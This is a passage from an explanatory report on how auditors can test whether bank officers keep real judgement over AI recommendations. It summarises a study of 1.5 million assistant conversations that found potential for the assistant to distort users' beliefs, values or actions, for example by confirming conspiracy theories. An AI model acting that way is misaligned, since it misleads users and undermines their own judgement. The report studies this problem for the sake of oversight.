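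If she agrees with her colleagues on 45 of the 50 files, her true rate is probably between 78% and 97%, which is a wide range for someone's job to depend on. Three people spending five minutes on each file need about 12 hours in total. The bank should also expect a few extra mistakes on these files unless it checks her answers against the system's.

An officer can do well in sessions without the system and still fail to use that ability to correct the system when it is on. In an experiment that Barot reviews, psychiatric clinicians chose treatments with or without an algorithm's recommendation. Overall the two groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the algorithm alone. But when the algorithm disagreed with a panel of experts, clinicians who had seen its recommendation did worse than those who hadn't, so some of them could evidently have chosen better without it.

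### Signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations

All these procedures interrupt somebody's work. Researchers can also look for signs in past conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, so the company helped to assess its own product. The team published its prompts and rating scales, so others can apply the method to other assistants.

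They looked for conversations that could lead a user in one of three directions:

- *reality distortion*, in which the user comes to hold false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms a conspiracy theory
- *value judgment distortion*, in which the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable
- *action distortion*, in which the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to her family.

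They also rated four conditions that might make these more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on each scale from "none" to "severe".

Anthropic reports severe cases of reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100 and action distortion in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

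These figures describe *potential*, since a transcript doesn't show what a user really values or what she did next. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret, and found them for action distortion in 0.018% of conversations. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, and then made remarks like "it wasn't me". That comes close to denying authorship, although the person pressed "send" and could have written something else. Sharma and colleagues think such figures are probably too low, because few people return to the same conversation to express regret.

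Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and fewer than average to those with signs that the users had acted against their values. A bank that asked its officers how satisfied they were with an assistant might therefore learn little about whether they were still deciding for themselves.

The accuracy of the ratings is another difficulty. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" as a match for "none". Errors matter more when counting something rare. The model rated about 1,140 conversations (0.076%) as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise. They add that they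 studied one company's consumer service and looked at each conversation alone, without following users over time.

*Who's in Charge?* was accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML, so it has had some outside review. Its definitions don't match any of the four tests. It assesses whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgements and actions fit her values, and it doesn't count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. An auditor could still adapt the method to the officer's conversations with an assistant, and flag those in which she asks what to do and replies "perfect" to the advice. But the transcript wouldn't show whether she had studied the file beforehand.

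### What can go wrong with any of these measures

An officer who knows that an auditor is watching will probably read more carefully. Shaw and Nave's participants overruled more wrong answers when they got money and feedback, and an audit that could get someone fired is a stronger incentive than 20 cents. Unannounced tests reduce this effect but are hard to keep secret in an office where coworkers talk to each other.

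If the bank rewards a measure, officers will find the easiest way to improve it. Officers with a quota of departures from the system's advice can most easily reverse borderline files, where nobody can prove them wrong, and those applicants then get an arbitrary answer. Officers who want a low weight on advice can guess what the system will say and enter that as their first verdict, so that they don't need to switch. Speed targets, by contrast, discourage officers from overriding the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that throughput measures shouldn't damage the careers of people who override a system. If the bank allows an officer 2.4 minutes per file, spending twenty minutes phoning an employer about one file puts her eight files behind.

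Results also go out of date. The same work cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. In the psychiatric experiment, clinicians who knew such systems better were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether or not it was right. An audit in the first month could therefore overstate how much people rely on a system later. The software changes as well, and an officer who had learned to distrust the old version's scores for self-employed applicants may not know where the new version fails. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* says it remains unclear how often to repeat these checks.

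The hardest problem is judging a single decision from an average. Douer and colleagues define causal share as the human's *expected* share, so a figure of 0.15 describes the officer's habits, not what she did on the plumber's file. A catch rate is also an average. If she catches half of all bad recommendations, an applicant who received one still can't tell whether she caught it. The ICO's recruitment cases showed how much involvement can vary within one process. For a single file, the auditor has to rely on evidence from that file, such as the officer's first verdict, the time she spent, or a note about a phone call.

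### Which tests are easiest to measure

The order below is for the tests as defined, with the least work first.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Result for a single file? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The bank's existing logs | Yes |
| Veto | A dummy file, and a check that reversals stand | Usually |
| Unaided ability | About 50 files without recommendations, and experts to mark them | No, only her general competence |
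| Understanding | Questions and altered copies for each file he examines | Only for those files, and with doubts |

The difference test comes first because the logs already contain both the recommendation and the outcome. They don't show what the human would have decided without seeing the recommendation, so the auditor also needs the verdicts the human gave before seeing it.

The veto test would be just as quick if the auditor only had to check for a veto button. It takes longer because he also has to find out whether managers punish or undo reversals, and employees may not tell him. Seeded errors don't reveal this, because an officer who misses all 30 may have had full power to stop them.

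Testing unaided ability takes more staff time than either, but the method is familiar from professional exams, and marking is simple once the bank has agreed on the right answers. Understanding comes last because the auditor can't observe it directly, and a false explanation can sound as good as a true one. Understanding also varies from file to file, so he can't examine 20 files and assume that the officer understood the other 980.
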